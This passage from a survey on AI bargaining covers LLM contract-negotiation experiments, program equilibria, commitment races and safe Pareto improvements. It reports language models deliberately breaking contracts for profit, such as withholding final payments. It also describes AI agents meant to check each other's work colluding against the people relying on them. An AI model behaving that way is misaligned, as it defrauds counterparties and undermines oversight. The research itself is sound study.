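Sajja and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning enabled. Every model negotiated in both roles with every model, including itself, making nine pairings. Each pairing negotiated three times in each of the six versions. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement.

In the four versions with little or no uncertainty, all nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. With high uncertainty, seven of nine did so when the food was worth more to the customer, and only three of nine when it was worth less. In that last version, a pizza is worth $12 to the customer and its ingredients cost $6 on average. About a quarter of each order never arrives, which raises the real cost to about $8 even before spoilage, and a caterer that plans for a normal week can easily promise too much.

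Across all six versions, 15.1% of the contracts left at least one party worse off than with no deal, and only 77.4% met the 95% standard. Caterers made most of the unworkable proposals. Depending on the model, 69% to 89% of their proposals were feasible, compared with at least 96% of customers' proposals.

None of the negotiated contracts contained a conditional clause, although Sajja and colleagues calculated that such clauses could have raised the parties' payoffs without making the contracts less reliable. The models included conditional clauses when told to, but the contracts became hardly more complete or easier to keep. The instruction was evidently not enough to make the models choose useful conditions.

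The simple concession program reached mutually beneficial contracts even in the hardest version, and its lead over the models grew as uncertainty increased. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because Sajja and colleagues ran it with many different targets and kept the best reliable contracts, but for the models they averaged each pairing's three results.

An agreement rate of 98% therefore says little about how well the models negotiated. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, designed a test called TERMS-Bench to separate what this figure mixes together. Language models bargain over a single price with a program whose price limit, urgency and attitude the researchers know and the model does not. When a deal is possible, an agent's average share of the surplus is

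(how often it agrees) × (its share when it agrees).

If two agents each close 98% of possible deals, but one gets 60% of the surplus in each deal and the other gets 30%, they end up with 59% and 29% of the total available surplus. In other episodes, the seller's minimum price is above the buyer's maximum, so any agreement is a mistake and a high deal rate is a bad sign.

Zhang and colleagues also diagnose poor results by repeating a negotiation and giving the model more information each time. First the model judges the other side from its offers and messages. Then it receives the correct probabilities for the other side's hidden traits, and finally the traits themselves. If the correct probabilities help, the model had drawn the wrong conclusions from the offers and messages. If it still does worse than the best strategy after being told the traits, it is failing to use what it knows.

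In a test of 13 models, the leading ones almost always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much surplus they obtained, how accurately they judged the other side and how well they followed the rules. This kind of diagnosis is easy when price is the only term, because anyone who knows both sides' price limits can tell whether a deal is possible. When the contract is in ordinary language, the evaluator must first work out what the parties could achieve under it, as Sajja and colleagues had to do.

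### Whether the models kept their contracts

Sajja and colleagues studied performance separately from negotiation by giving the models 180 artificial contracts to carry out against the programmed strategies. They prompted the models only to maximise their own payoff. The table shows the results for caterers.

| Caterer | Broke the contract first, against a conditional complier | Average profit against a conditional complier | Average profit against an exploiter |
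|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | $53.9 | −$19.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | $54.7 | $0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | $40.7 | −$11.4 |
| Programmed conditional complier | 2.8% | $49.0 | $0 |

Customers broke contracts too. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90% of its games, usually by withholding the last of the six payments after receiving all the food. This raised its average payoff to $366, compared with $344 for the programmed customer. The model broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

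These breaches were about as common when a contract was 95% likely to be satisfiable as when it was 55% likely, so the difficulty of the contracts does not explain them. In one case, a Claude Opus 5 caterer delivered everything until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, and then decided that stopping was cheaper. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate but only 55.6% of the caterers'.

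When Sajja and colleagues used the prompt to forbid the models to break a contract first, or to tell them that they would deal with the same party again, the rate at which they broke contracts fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With both additions, customers' payoffs fell towards the programmed complier's and caterers' payoffs fell well below it, which shows that much of the models' advantage had come from breaking contracts.

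The high rates are less surprising given the incentives. ContractSim has no courts, its contracts don't execute themselves, and each game ends after week 11. An agent that cares only about its payoff in that game gains by skipping the last payment, just as each prisoner gains by confessing. The results show what these models do when a prompt rewards only profit and nothing punishes a breach, but not how often they would break a contract that a court could enforce, or one with a partner they needed next year.

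The models also carried out contracts that they had not negotiated, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent that has just bargained for a promise is more likely to keep it. The parties could not renegotiate, which leaves Segal's dispute with Maskin and Tirole untested. The researchers checked by hand that their translator had handled every negotiated contract correctly, but those contracts contained only prices and schedules. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an unusual clause that no one had prepared it for.

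## Agreements made through conditional programs

The language models in ContractSim broke contracts when nothing punished a breach. Parties without a court could instead let computer programs decide for them. In a *program game*, each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses its player's action. Each program can therefore make its cooperation depend on how the other one works.

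Suppose the bakery and the café must each decide, once, whether to recommend the other to its customers. Recommending the other costs a business some sales, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell lists the bakery's payoff first.

| | Café cooperates | Café defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Bakery defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A promise to do whatever the other side does is not enough to determine the outcome. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, point out that if both parties make this promise, they can keep it either by both cooperating or by both defecting. If one promises to match the other and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome fits both promises. Programs avoid these problems by responding to each other's text, which is fixed before anyone acts.

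### Cooperating only with a copy

In the 1980s, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard described a simple program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Tennenholtz (2004) built a general theory around the same idea in *Program Equilibrium*.

If both parties submit this program, the texts match and each party gets 3. If the café submits anything else, the bakery's program defects, so the café gets at most 1. The same is true for the bakery. Neither can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, or a *program equilibrium*. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

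The cooperative equilibrium is fragile because it requires the two programs to have exactly the same text. If the café's programmer types an extra space, both programs defect. They also defect if one programmer writes "if the texts match, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Programmers who talk beforehand can agree on a text, but they are unlikely to write the same one if they work separately.

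A program that checks its opponent's text only loosely is easier to cheat. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld recalls an early tournament where many programs searched their opponent's text for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained the words they looked for and defected anyway.

### Which payoffs programs can support

Tennenholtz's method extends to any game with finitely many actions. Everyone submits the same text, which lists what each player should do and how the others should punish a player whose text differs. The harshest punishment limits that player to its *minimax value*, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the recommendation game, this value is 1.

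Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any combination of payoffs that gives every player at least its minimax value, as long as the players can reach it by randomising independently. Game theorists call this kind of result a *folk theorem*.

Independent randomising leaves out some agreements that Nash's theory allows. Kalai and colleagues give an example that fits two businesses deciding whether to open a stall at a festival with room for only one. If both open, each gets 2. If only one opens, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither opens, both get 0. A coin toss to decide who opens would be worth 5 to each, but two programs that draw their random numbers separately cannot arrange this. If each stays away with probability q, each gets an average of

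2(1 − q)² + 10q(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 3/8, where it equals 3.125.

Kalai and colleagues prove a stronger theorem for two players, where the commitments themselves can produce the coin toss. Each party includes a random number between 0 and 1 in its commitment. The commitments add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is below 0.5, the bakery opens its stall; otherwise, the café does. Neither party can change the odds, because the result is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 as long as the other party's number is random. If the parties name different lotteries, both open stalls and get 2, so neither gains by departing from the plan.

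With this method, two parties can reach any payoff pair that is possible with lotteries and gives each at least its minimax value. Neither may see the other's number before choosing its own. Kalai and colleagues suggest that, in a similar lottery, each party could publish a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. The outcome would depend on whether both parties used the same number of primes. In practice, until a party revealed its primes, only that party could tell how many it had used.

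### Too many ways to cooperate

These theorems show that cooperation is possible, but not which cooperative outcome the parties will choose. In the recommendation game, suppose both submit the same program, which tells the bakery always to cooperate, the café to defect half the time, and either one to defect if the submitted texts differ. The bakery gets 1.5 on average and the café gets 4. This is an equilibrium, because a bakery that changed its program would get at most 1. The version with the roles reversed and the equal outcome of 3 each are also equilibria.

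The parties therefore still have a bargaining problem, with (1, 1) as the disagreement point. The game is symmetric, so Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution both give each party 3, but the program game doesn't make the parties follow either one. If each party submits the text that gives it 4, the texts differ and both get 1, although both would have got more if they had submitted the same one of those texts.

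Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office with an unlimited supply of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. Without talking, they would probably pick different contracts. Non-binding talk makes agreement fairly likely, but the parties then have to bargain while they talk. A richer language of commitments gives them more outcomes to choose from, but also makes it easier to choose commitments that don't match.

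### Cooperation by proof

A program is less fragile if it bases its choice on the other program's behavior rather than on the exact text of its code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) presents one such program, FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

If the proof system never proves anything false, no program can exploit FairBot. FairBot cooperates only when the other program will cooperate, so an opponent can get 3 by cooperating but never 5. FairBot's behavior against a copy of itself is less obvious, because each copy seems to need a proof about the other's search before its own search can succeed.

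The answer comes from *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. The derivation in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) has two steps:

1. If a proof of P exists, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. The proof system can establish this by examining the code, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
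2. Löb's theorem holds that whenever the system can prove a sentence of that form, it can also prove P itself. A proof of P therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The theorem's proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then P is true." Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of P, and by step 1 a proof of P makes P true. So if L is provable, P is true. That is what L states, so this argument proves L. Therefore L is provable and P is true.

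A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect sounds friendlier, but by the same reasoning, two copies of it defect against each other. If a proof exists that the program defects against its copy, the program finds the proof and defects. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

FairBot as described cannot run on a real computer, because no method can always tell whether a statement has a proof. A practical version stops after checking proofs of up to k characters, where k might be a million. Andrew Critch extended Löb's theorem to such limited searches in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Two copies still cooperate if k is large enough to fit the proof of their cooperation. That proof contains the number k but doesn't go through k steps, so raising k from a million to a billion adds only three digits wherever the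 number appears.

A program can't find a useful proof by trying every text, because there are more than 10^141 texts of just 100 letters. It needs a good search method and an opponent whose code is organised well enough to analyse. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

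### Cooperation by simulation

Running the other program is often easier than proving something about it. But if the bakery's program runs the café's to see what it does, and the café's program runs the bakery's for the same reason, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that follows two rules:

- With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
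- Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and do whatever it does.

When two copies meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level, the program cooperates immediately with probability ε. Eventually one does, and each level above copies the cooperation, so both programs always cooperate. With ε = 0.25, each program's chain averages three simulations and exceeds 20 about 0.2% of the time. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

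A program that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 the rest of the time, which averages 1 + 4ε. This is less than the 3 it could get by cooperating as long as ε is below 1/2. An opponent that randomises can do better than one that always defects, however. Suppose it cooperates with probability q, and its random draws in the simulation are independent of its draws in the real game. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability

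c = ε + (1 − ε)q,

and the opponent's average payoff is

3qc + (1 − q)(5c + 1 − c) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

This equals 3 at q = 1. The curve is concave, so no other q gives more than 3 if the slope at q = 1 is nonnegative. That slope is 1 − 3ε, so the condition is ε ≤ 1/3.

| ε | Always defects | Cooperates half the time | Cooperates 5/6 of the time | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
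| 0.1 | 1.40 | 2.43 | 2.86 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 2.98 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.60 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 3 |

At ε = 0.4, an opponent gains by defecting one time in six, though not by defecting every time. The calculation covers any opponent that finishes running, however complicated its code, because every such opponent has some probability q of cooperating with this program. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs, and would be 2/3 if a lone defector got 4 instead of 5. A smaller ε gives more protection but makes the chain of simulations longer.

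*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the simulating program and FairBot also cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulating program, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, so the simulating program would cooperate too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Programmers can therefore reach an agreement even if one uses simulation and the other uses proofs, whereas the copy-matching program defects against both of these programs.

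FairBot and the simulating program share a minor weakness, which is that they cooperate with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so they get 3 when they could get 5 by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. Oesterheld had to relax this test slightly to make PrudentBot cooperate with the simulating program, which cooperates with any program with probability at least ε.

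Simulation is harder with three players, because each program has two others to run. At ε = 0.2, each simulation would start 1.6 new ones on average, and the total could grow without end. Cooper and colleagues prevent this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how many levels deep the simulations go. They prove a folk theorem for these programs. Without shared randomness, simulation cannot support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

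### Contracts that refer to contracts

Human institutions sometimes make similar commitments. Pennsylvania's income tax exempts workers who live in states that have a reciprocal agreement with Pennsylvania. A state that wants to exempt only residents of states with a law like its own has to write a law that describes itself. The law cannot quote itself in full, because the quotation would have to contain another quotation, and so on.

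Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, show how to write such contracts in a formal language that includes arithmetic. They give every possible text a number, called its *Gödel code*. The parties can then proceed as follows:

1. Write a template with a blank: "Cooperate if the other contract is what you get by taking text number ___ and writing that number in its blank. Otherwise, defect."
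2. Find the template's own number. Suppose it is 5,012.
3. Write 5,012 in the blank.

A reader following the finished contract takes text 5,012, the template, and writes 5,012 in its blank. This produces the finished contract itself, so the contract requires cooperation only with an exact copy. Contracts for different roles can refer to each other in the same way, for example when one state grants a full exemption and the other a partial one.

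The language also lets a party promise to cooperate with any contract that has the same effect as a given one, whatever its wording. In principle, this removes the problem of the stray space. But no program can decide for every pair of contracts whether they have the same effect, so a judge might be unable to work out what such a contract requires. Peters and Szentes note that a computer can evaluate the contracts they need for their main results.

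When everyone knows everyone's payoffs, contracts that refer to each other yield another folk theorem. With private information, they support fewer outcomes than a central mediator could. Offering a contract can reveal what a party knows, and the other side's contract can respond to it. A party may therefore prefer a contract that rules out some actions but leaves the final choice open, so that it can use its information later without revealing it now. Szentes (2009), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, finds that equilibrium contracts in a related setting are generally incomplete in this sense.

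Conditional commitments can also help parties share information. In an example by Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and it takes two people to dig it up. Each person lives at a different one of these places and knows only whether the treasure is there. They cannot talk, and without conditional commitments they can meet at the treasure at most two thirds of the time. Suppose each can choose between a "stubborn" commitment to stay home and a "flexible" commitment to go to the other's home if the other is stubborn and to the third place if the other is flexible. If each is stubborn exactly when the treasure is at their own home, they always find it.

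*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* also lets a program disclose private information only if the other program meets its conditions. The café could then reveal that it expects a busy month, but only to a program that would not use this to raise the price. The paper gives conditions under which such programs can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

### What each side has to see

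In all these designs, each party must be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run. If the café could show one program and run another, it would show the copy-matching program and run one that defects. The parties also need to prevent changes after the programs have read each other. Finally, the programs must control the actions the agreement covers. A program can transfer money, but an agreement about next month's bread still depends on someone being willing to bake it.

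Imperfect verification can be enough. Suppose the bakery's copy-matching program detects a substitute with probability r and otherwise mistakes it for a copy. If the café submits an always-defect program, it gets 5 if the substitution goes unnoticed and 1 if not, or 5 − 4r on average. It gets 3 by submitting a real copy, so the check needs to catch at least half of all substitutions. If a lone defector could get 50 instead of 5, the check would need to catch about 96%.

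Oesterheld suggests in the interview that a charity could publish the code of an AI system that decides its donations, so that other donors' systems could respond to it. Most parties will know much less about each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call full transparency a strong assumption, because a company may let others query its AI model without showing them how it works inside. In their model, a program receives a probability for each program the opponent might have submitted, instead of the opponent's code. The result is an ordinary program game if these probabilities always identify the opponent's program, and the original game if they are the same whatever the opponent submits.

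In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency let equilibria sustain more cooperation. It also led to more cooperation in a simulated evolutionary process in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. They do not assume that this is good for everyone, because they are concerned with AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. If those agents cooperated, they would be colluding against the people relying on them. Designers of such systems might therefore want to limit what the agents can learn about each other.

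## Incompatible commitments and how to limit their cost

Submitting a program that defects against anyone who submits a different text is a threat. The more actions the parties can take, the more ways they have to hurt each other as well as to cooperate. New threats add no possible agreements, but they can make the disagreement point worse, and this can change which agreement the parties reach.

### Choosing a threat

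In Nash's 1953 paper, the parties choose the disagreement point themselves. Each picks a threat and learns the other's. Each then states a demand, and if the demands are incompatible, both must carry out their threats. Nash assumed that threats were binding because a party would rarely want to carry one out for its own sake.

Suppose the bakery and the café are dividing a surplus of 100 in money. The bakery could threaten to open a stall outside the café, and the café could threaten to campaign against the bakery's bread. Carrying out either threat would cost the business that made it 10 and the other 40. If the bakery would end up with t1 and the café with t2 without an agreement, Nash's solution gives the bakery (100 + t1 − t2)/2.

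| Who makes a threat | Bakery and café if talks fail | Agreed division |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
| Bakery | −10 and −40 | 65 and 35 |
| Café | −40 and −10 | 35 and 65 |
| Both | −50 and −50 | 50 and 50 |

A party gains from making a threat if carrying it out would hurt the other party more. Here each party does better by making a threat, whatever the other does, so both make one. They still divide the surplus equally, but each would now lose 50 if they failed to agree. In Nash's theory, rational parties always agree and so avoid this loss, but parties who bind themselves to incompatible demands incur it.

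### Two demands for 60

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) researches conflict between AI systems. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026), its plan for work on incompatible commitments, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same.

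Suppose the bakery and the café can each either lock in a demand for 60 of the 100 or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they split the 100 equally. If only one locks in, the other accepts 40.

| | Café stays flexible | Café locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Bakery locks in 60** | 60, 40 | −50, −50 |

If the café locks in with probability q, the bakery gets 60(1 − q) − 50q on average by locking in and 50(1 − q) + 40q by staying flexible. Locking in is better when q is below 10%. Two parties who each think the other will probably give way can therefore both lock in and end up in conflict, even though each acted sensibly given its beliefs.

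The café could try to avoid this by promising to drop its demand if it learns that the bakery has locked in an incompatible one. But if the bakery can see this promise, it knows that it can safely lock in its own demand. If the café would accept any division rather than fight, the bakery could demand 99. DiGiovanni points out that each side may therefore keep its commitment unconditional.

### The race to commit first

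The table describes a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel before the other driver does. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them could have the same reason to commit as early as possible. He calls this danger a *commitment race*, a term he takes from Daniel Kokotajlo. In a large agreement space, a party that hurries to commit may bind itself before it has found the best deals or learned what the other side wants.

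Closer monitoring might slow the race. A country that watches its rival carefully will probably notice preparations for a doomsday device, so the two are less likely to commit at the same moment without knowing what the other is doing. But monitoring also makes commitments more useful, because a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen. Clifton leaves open when each effect is stronger.

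A party can also make aggressive commitments unprofitable. If the café considers an equal split fair, it could accept a demand for 60 only 90% of the time and fight otherwise. The bakery would then average 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 50 = 49, which is less than the 50 it could get by asking for an equal split. This deters a bakery that knows the policy before it commits. But a bakery that expected a softer café may already have committed to 60, and the two would then fight 10% of the time. Parties who disagree about which division is fair, for example because they use different bargaining solutions, could also punish each other's honest demands.

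The café could instead make sure that it cannot see early commitments. This is one of the moves in a model published in June 2026 by DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. The model divides an interaction between two agents, Alice and Bob, at the time T when both first know which program the other has committed to. After T, the programs exchange demands and state what each will do if the talks fail. Before T, each agent can do three things:

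- It can commit to a program or to a partial constraint, such as never accepting less than 50%, or hand its later decisions to a successor.
- It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, for example by thinking more or by developing better ways to commit.

Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet commit to it credibly. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime to influence her choice. If she closes her channel, his commitment cannot influence her, so he has less reason to make it. But Bob may close his own channel for the same reason, and both may then commit without seeing what the other has done.

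DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, hold accurate beliefs about each other or commit simultaneously. The model is therefore suitable for studying the clash over 60%, which is not an equilibrium because either party would have done better by staying flexible. But the model is a qualitative sketch and doesn't yet predict how often races end badly. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and nobody has private information, and it leaves out reputation.

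### Keeping the demands and replacing the conflict

If the parties can't prevent incompatible demands, they may still be able to reduce the damage. A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, whatever their original strategies. They can therefore adopt an SPI without agreeing on a fair division or predicting each other's demands.

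One way to achieve this is with *renegotiation programs*, which DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define for program games. Each party starts with the program it would have used anyway, called its default, and wraps it in some further instructions:

1. If the other side isn't using a renegotiation program, run the default.
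2. Otherwise, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs would replace that outcome with the same Pareto improvement, carry out the improvement.
4. If not, act as the default would have done.

Suppose the bakery and the café would both replace conflict with walking away, which is worth 0 to each.

| Bakery's demand | Café's demand | Result of the defaults | Result with renegotiation |
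|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 60 | 60 | −50 and −50 | 0 and 0 |

For any given pair of demands, neither party loses. Each also keeps its bargaining position, because its program still demands 60 and refuses 40.

Clifton gives a related example from Robert Powell. Two countries dispute an indivisible territory worth 100 to each. One has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting, so war is worth 50 to the stronger country and 10 to the weaker. Drawing lots with the same odds would instead be worth 70 and 30. The countries would have to agree on the odds, perhaps by using a war simulator that both trust.

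Changing the agents' goals can have the same effect as changing their programs. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the first formal model of SPIs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In this model, each party delegates the bargaining to a representative. By default, the parties tell their representatives to play the real game as well as they can, but the parties can instead agree to rule out some strategies and give their representatives different utilities.

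Suppose the bakery and the café both forbid their representatives to carry out the threats, but tell them to treat walking away as worth −50 to each side. The representatives then face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. If they fail to agree, the bakery and the café each get 0 instead of −50. The argument assumes that the representatives ignore any strategy that is worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. It doesn't require assigning probabilities to their demands.

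### Deflecting threats

An agent can also protect itself by adopting a *surrogate goal*, an idea that Clifton credits to Tobias Baumann. The agent starts to care about something that did not matter to it before, so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally valued.

Suppose the bakery threatens to open the stall unless the café makes a concession. The stall would cost the bakery 10 and the café 40. The café could respond as follows:

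1. It hands its negotiations to an agent that treats the destruction of 9 worth of the bakery's own flour as if it were as bad as the stall.
2. The agent is just as likely to give in to a threat against the flour as to a threat to open the stall.
3. The bakery prefers to threaten the flour, because carrying out that threat would cost it 9 instead of 10.
4. If the agent refuses and the bakery carries out the threat, the bakery loses 9. The café loses nothing that it originally cared about.

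The bakery's loss from destroying the flour has to stay close to 10. If it lost nothing when a threat failed, it would have reason to make more threats. The small reduction in its loss compensates the bakery for the risk that the café's agent doesn't really care about flour.

The order of decisions probably matters too. If the café chose its policy on concessions after concluding that the bakery would only destroy flour, it would refuse every demand. The bakery would then go back to threatening to open the stall. According to DiGiovanni's agenda, surrogate goals may therefore work only if the agent adopts them before any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already cares about the flour has a reason not to provoke the threat.

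### Finding an improvement and checking it

A larger space of actions gives the parties more ways to construct SPIs, but they still have to find one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this is NP-complete under specific assumptions about how the representatives play, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It is hard because the parties need to find a part of the full game that has the same structure as the game they would play by default. If each side would normally choose among 10 actions and has 30 in total, there are about 10^28 ways to match both sides' default actions to actions in the full game.

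Verification is another obstacle. The café can see whether the bakery opened a stall, but not whether the bakery's representative treats walking away as worth −50. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore look for SPIs based on promises that outsiders can check by watching what the parties do.

In the main example, two countries claim a newly navigable seaway. Each can announce its claim or send its navy. If both announce, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10. They could also claim each other's established waters, but doing so alone provokes international outrage, so by default neither does. If both claimed each other's waters and only one sent its navy, that country would get 8 and the other −1. Their total of 7 would be higher than the total in any default outcome.

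The countries can use this otherwise useless option in a *token game*. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announce" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. For each combination of words, they have promised to carry out a particular lottery over real actions. These lotteries turn every original payoff v into 0.6v + 2.

| Written on the papers | Original payoffs | Payoffs from the lottery |
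|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One "navy", one "announce" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

For the second row, for example, the countries claim the full seaway, and a draw with two-to-one odds decides which of them sends its navy. For the last row, Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5, but their formula requires −4, which a fair coin toss between joint announcement and naval war would provide. The new payoffs are the old ones rescaled, so the countries should write down whatever they would have done in the real dispute. Observers can then check that they follow the draw.

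A token game would not help the bakery and the café in the clash over 60. Because 60 and 40 are already efficient, the rescaling would have to leave both numbers unchanged. If a formula mv + b leaves two numbers unchanged, it leaves every number unchanged, so conflict would still be worth −50. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that the same is true in any two-party game with at least two different default outcomes that nobody can improve on.

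| Commitment | What the others must verify | Difficulty of finding an SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Give representatives new utilities | How the representatives make decisions | NP-complete |
| Give up certain actions | That the party doesn't use them | NP-complete |
| Play a token game with lotteries | That the parties follow the draw | Polynomial time |
| Let all parties' default choices determine a new outcome | What each would have done by default | Polynomial time |
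| Let one party replace its own default choice | What that party would have done by default | NP-hard |

If all parties can reveal their default choices, they can find a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) whenever some possible default outcome is inefficient. This would cover the clash over 60, but a party can rarely prove what it would otherwise have done. Even the polynomial-time methods start from a complete table of actions and payoffs, so they help little when parties have 10^30 possible actions.

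*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) applies the same approach to an outsider who decides which game others will play. When two games each have several equilibria, the outsider often can't tell which game is better, but may be able to infer it from assumptions about how the games' outcomes correspond.

### Demanding more because failure costs less

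An SPI is safe for any given demands, but parties who expect protection may raise their demands. Economists call this moral hazard. In the locked-in demands example, suppose both parties know that a clash will be worth 0 to each instead of −50. Locking in is then worthwhile as long as the chance that the other side has done so is below 20%, up from 10%. In the symmetric equilibrium, each party locks in with the probability that makes the other indifferent, so that probability also rises from 10% to 20%.

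| Result of a clash | Each locks in with probability | Chance of a clash | Average for each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 each | 10% | 1% | 49 |
| 0 each, but demands stay the same | 10% | 1% | 49.5 |
| 0 each, and demands adjust | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 40 each, and demands adjust | 100% | 100% | 40 |

If the parties adjust their demands in response to the protection, it leaves them both worse off. A more generous fallback adds to the problem. When a clash is worth 40, a party never gets less by locking in than by giving way, so both lock in and neither gets the equal split.

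DiGiovanni's agenda considers two conditions that could prevent this. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the SPI. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60 from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 without the prospect of protection, could satisfy the first condition but not the second.

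The fall from 49 to 48 is consistent with participation independence, because each party chooses its demand without seeing whether the other takes part. Foreknowledge independence would keep the average at 49.5. DiGiovanni says the argument for requiring this second condition is less clear, and that researchers haven't settled how to define either condition. The second condition would also be hard for an outsider to verify, because it concerns what a party would have decided if its expectations had been different.

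### Agreeing on a fallback

The parties also have to choose among SPIs. The bakery wants to replace conflict with a 60–40 division in its favour, and the café wants the reverse. If each accepts only its own proposal, the conflict happens anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that doesn't assume a Nash equilibrium. Each player chooses the program that is best given its beliefs about the other, and those beliefs may be wrong. In their example, two people's AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. The assistants may both insist on their own person's favourite slot because each expects the other to yield. In that case there is no meeting, and both people get 0.

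The solution lets each program name a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient point from the overlap; if not, the programs carry out their defaults. The important step is that each player adds to its set the fallbacks that give the other player exactly the lowest payoff the other gets in any efficient outcome, or the other's default payoff if that is higher. These fallbacks must also give the player itself at least the corresponding amount, calculated from its own payoffs.

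Suppose the bakery and the café can divide the 100 in any way. The lowest efficient payoff for either is 0, when the other takes everything. If they clash, each gets −50. The bakery therefore accepts any fallback that gives the café 0 and itself at least 0. Likewise, the café accepts any that gives the bakery 0 and itself at least 0. The only fallback both accept is (0, 0). In the meeting example, it is (1, 1). Each player is thus sure of at least what it would get by giving in completely.

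The fallback is set low, at no more than the café would have got by accepting the bakery's most extreme demand, so the café shouldn't gain by bargaining harder to reach it. A player that offered more could lose a better deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players do not always have an incentive to go beyond this minimum, so the method can't guarantee more.

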